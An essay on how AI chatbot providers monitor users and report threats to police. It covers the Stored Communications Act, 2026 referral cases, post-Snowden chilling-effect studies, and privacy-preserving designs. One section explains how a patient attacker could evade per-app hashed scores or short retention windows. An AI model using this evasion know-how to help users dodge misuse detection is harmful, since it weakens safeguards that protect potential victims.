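The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily disclosing the contents to the government. An emergency exception lets a company disclose them if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. The exception doesn't require the company to report.

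Congress wrote the Act with email and remote data storage in mind, and it is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbot conversations. If it doesn't, providers have more freedom to report users, limited mainly by their own policies and other privacy laws.

Anthropic's rules on government requests normally require valid legal process, with an exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026). Its privacy policy is broader. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a clause that allows disclosure to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". A threat to burn down an empty warehouse could therefore satisfy the privacy policy but not the Act's emergency exception. The Act separately allows a company to disclose data to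 protect its own property, which might cover a threat against Anthropic's offices.

The emergency exception covers disclosure to federal, state and local authorities in the United States, not to foreign police. That may be why OpenAI sent the Brazilian case through the FBI. Once the FBI passes on a report, the consequences depend on the laws and habits of the police who receive it.

### Threats, a joke and a diary

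News reports describe at least three cases in 2026 in which Anthropic reported a Claude user over a threat of violence.

The first was in San Francisco. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts local reporting that a user claimed on a Friday in August to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the target. Anthropic banned the account and told the police the following Tuesday. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by September 4. The four-day delay is hard to reconcile with an emergency, though Anthropic may not have seen the messages until after the weekend.

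On September 26, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. A day later she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and human reviewers reported them. Deputies arrested the woman at home, and she faces a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she had described using AI like a "diary".

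In November, a man near Seoul who was annoyed by Claude's answers threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that police searched his home for explosives on December 2, found nothing dangerous and closed the case. They thought he had probably been joking. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, by the Korean journalist 김 (2026), adds that he sent the message on November 24 and that police identified him partly through his IP address.

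There may be other cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions sharing intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate" after the company disrupted hackers, fraudsters and others who misused AI.

All three users made an explicit threat in a single message, so a request-level monitor could have found them without any account score. The police needed identifying data to reach them, but a provider may hold that data even if it doesn't score users. These cases are therefore weak evidence that person-level scoring prevents violence. They also don't show that the referrals were mistakes, because a man who had planned an attack would also say he had been joking.

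Users can't easily predict what will lead to a referral. Brinsa describes a November 2026 study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno of what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell people who seek help with violence. The companies' terms explained what users may not do but gave little information about who handles violations. When the researchers asked the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it didn't know Anthropic's thresholds for review. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 said that threats go automatically to human moderators for real-time review, although under the English-language terms for the ERNIE preview, the operator isn't required to review content.

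### What people did after the 2013 disclosures

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they think someone is watching. The best-known evidence comes from comparing behaviour before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency could collect. Researchers could make this comparison because the news reached millions of people at once.

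In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about 20% after the disclosures, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Reading these articles is legal, and most of the readers were presumably students or people following the news.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's data on search volumes. An early version covered 282 search terms in 11 countries, and a later one covered 41 countries. Independent raters judged how likely each term was to embarrass the searcher or get them into trouble with the government. Searches for sensitive terms fell by only a few per cent relative to others. Outside the United States, part of the drop was in searches about health,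 which were unrelated to terrorism.

PEN America, a writers' association, surveyed more than 500 American writers in October 2013, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. Writers who worried about surveillance may have been more likely to reply.

By contrast, *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Sören Preibusch, 2015) found little lasting change in web searches, page visits or the use of privacy tools, despite continuing news coverage. The two results are compatible, because people may avoid a few sensitive subjects without doing much else to protect themselves.

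The Wikipedia and Google studies measured totals, which can't show who stopped reading or why. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. Penney compared the terrorism articles with less sensitive ones to reduce this problem, but a comparison group can't remove it completely.

### How much of this applies to chatbots

The 2013 studies make it plausible that some people will avoid lawful subjects once they learn that a chatbot's provider monitors them, but the size of the effect could be quite different. People may tell a chatbot about their marriage, debts and worst thoughts, so they have more to hide than when they type a few words into a search engine. But a company that blocks malware may frighten them less than a spy agency does.

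Many users may not be deterred because they don't know about the monitoring. Jabari Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Some wrongly believed that the medical privacy rules that bind a therapist also protected these conversations. The Florida woman's remark about a diary suggests a similar misunderstanding. The sample was too small to show how common this belief is, and the study didn't measure whether people wrote less after learning that the rules didn't apply.

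Deterrence could therefore grow as arrests make the news. After the Florida arrest, the sheriff publicly warned AI users that they are "never truly anonymous". A researcher could treat such an announcement as a small version of the Snowden disclosures and check whether local users' questions changed, but only the provider has the data.

### People in distress

The most worrying possibility is that people thinking about suicide will stop asking for help. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week, about 0.15% of its users, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Many people therefore confide in ChatGPT despite the monitoring, but the estimate doesn't measure how many others kept quiet.

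OpenAI treats users at risk of self-harm differently from people who threaten others. ChatGPT offers them crisis resources and encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A frightened person may not know about this distinction, particularly after reading that police went to a chatbot user's home. It is also less clear for someone who is both suicidal and angry at a relative.

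Teenagers have another reason to keep quiet. If a parent has linked accounts with a teenager, OpenAI may notify the parent when its systems and reviewers find signs of acute distress, though the parent doesn't see the conversation. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told these parents when it bans their teenager over violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). An alert could save a life, but a teenager whose parent is the source of the distress might stop writing about it.

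In an experiment by Carol Ford and colleagues (1997), 562 Californian high school students listened to a recording of a doctor's visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised confidentiality with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in the third. Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard neither. Of those promised complete confidentiality, 72% were willing to return, compared with 62% of those told there were exceptions. An AI provider that keeps chats private except in emergencies makes the second kind of promise. The students were imagining a visit to a doctor, though, and people in a crisis may behave differently.

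Small effects would matter at this scale. About 1.2 million people a week now talk to ChatGPT about suicide, so if monitoring deterred even 1% as many, 12,000 people a week would not bring it up. Outside researchers could hardly detect this. A trial would need about a million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a 10% drop in a rate of 0.15%. OpenAI could run such a study, for example by introducing a clearer notice about monitoring in some countries before others, but it would see only whether people wrote less, not whether they had called a friend or a doctor instead.

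### Would a lasting score deter more than a blocked request?

In theory it should. If a provider only blocks requests, a user who asks an innocent question risks little more than not getting an answer. If flags also count against the account, asking can leave the user worse off than keeping quiet. Suppose an answer is worth b to the user, p is the chance that the user expects of a flag, and L is the lasting loss from that flag. Asking is worthwhile only if:

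(1 − p) × b > p × L

With request-level blocking alone, L is zero, so asking is always worthwhile. But suppose a programmer thinks a security question has a 2% chance of triggering a restriction that would lose them 100 hours of work. Asking is then worthwhile only if the answer saves more than about two hours. The programmer will stop asking small security questions, including the ones that would have made a client's website safer.

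The calculation depends on what users believe, not on the provider's real thresholds. Users won't be deterred by a score they have never heard of, but a rumour that one bad word can end an account may deter thousands. A published policy of giving only a warning the first time would bring L close to zero for someone with a clean record. But a vague warning may lead a user to avoid the whole subject, because they can't tell which request caused the problem.

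OpenAI's October 2026 changes include a restriction that applies to everyone and others that depend on a user's chats, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. It will also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. If ChatGPT ends several chats because someone seems fixated on violence, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. A person troubled by unwanted violent thoughts may decide not to mention them again because of the last two rules, whereas a historian who gets less detail under the first has no reason to stop asking.

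No published study appears to compare the deterrent effect of a blocked request with that of an account score. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give volunteers a chatbot and a list of lawful but sensitive research tasks, tell all of them that the chatbot may block some requests, and tell half that flags will also affect their access for 90 days. The difference between the two groups' questions would provide an estimate of the extra deterrence. That estimate would probably be too low, because volunteers have less to lose than people with years of work in an account.

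Some deterrence is intended, because a lasting score is useful if it persuades a would-be attacker to give up. A provider would have to weigh that benefit against the innocent questions that people stop asking. The attacker may also switch to a model that runs on a private computer, an option that a person in distress may not know about.

### Designs that collect less

Providers can reduce what they collect, but most of the savings make some kind of misuse harder to find.

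Hashed identifiers hide end users' names from the provider. If each developer adds its own secret value before hashing, the provider can't match one person across two apps. An attacker could therefore spread requests over several apps and keep a low score in each. In an emergency, the provider may also have to ask the developer who the user is, which takes time.

Short retention limits what a thief or a court can obtain, but it also removes evidence of slow attacks. If an attacker takes one step of a five-step plan every ten days, a provider that deletes everything after 30 days never has more than three steps on record, and one that deletes after seven days never has more than one. Lucas and colleagues studied Belgian card payments and found that very recent history provided much of the benefit, which supports short retention for stolen accounts. Their finding is less relevant to a patient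 attacker who uses their own account.

A provider could keep separate scores for cybersecurity, biology, violence and self-harm. A user who mentioned depression in March would then not face stricter checks on code in April. Separate scores would, however, give weaker evidence about people whose misuse covers several subjects. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, three independent flags on one score implied a 44% chance of misuse, but one flag on each of three separate scores would imply only 0.2% on each. A provider could combine scores only for subjects that plausibly belong together, such as threats of violence and questions about explosives, since it has little reason to combine malware with self-harm.

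Aggregate analysis looks for patterns across many accounts without rating individuals, as Anthropic's Clio does in its research version. A stricter method, differential privacy, adds random noise to each count. It guarantees that including or removing any one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For a simple count of accounts with ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, and the noise is typically around 10 accounts in either direction. A network of 2,000 accounts using the same prompt would still stand out, but a single person planning an attack would be lost in the noise. Better analysis could not change that, because the method guarantees that individuals stay hidden.

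Separating names from conversations reduces detection much less. Reviewers could read flagged chats labeled with a code instead of the user's name, and a second employee could reveal the name only after approving a police referral. This would delay an emergency referral by a few minutes, and it couldn't hide identifying details that users type themselves. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems, but doesn't specify whether they can see a user's name.
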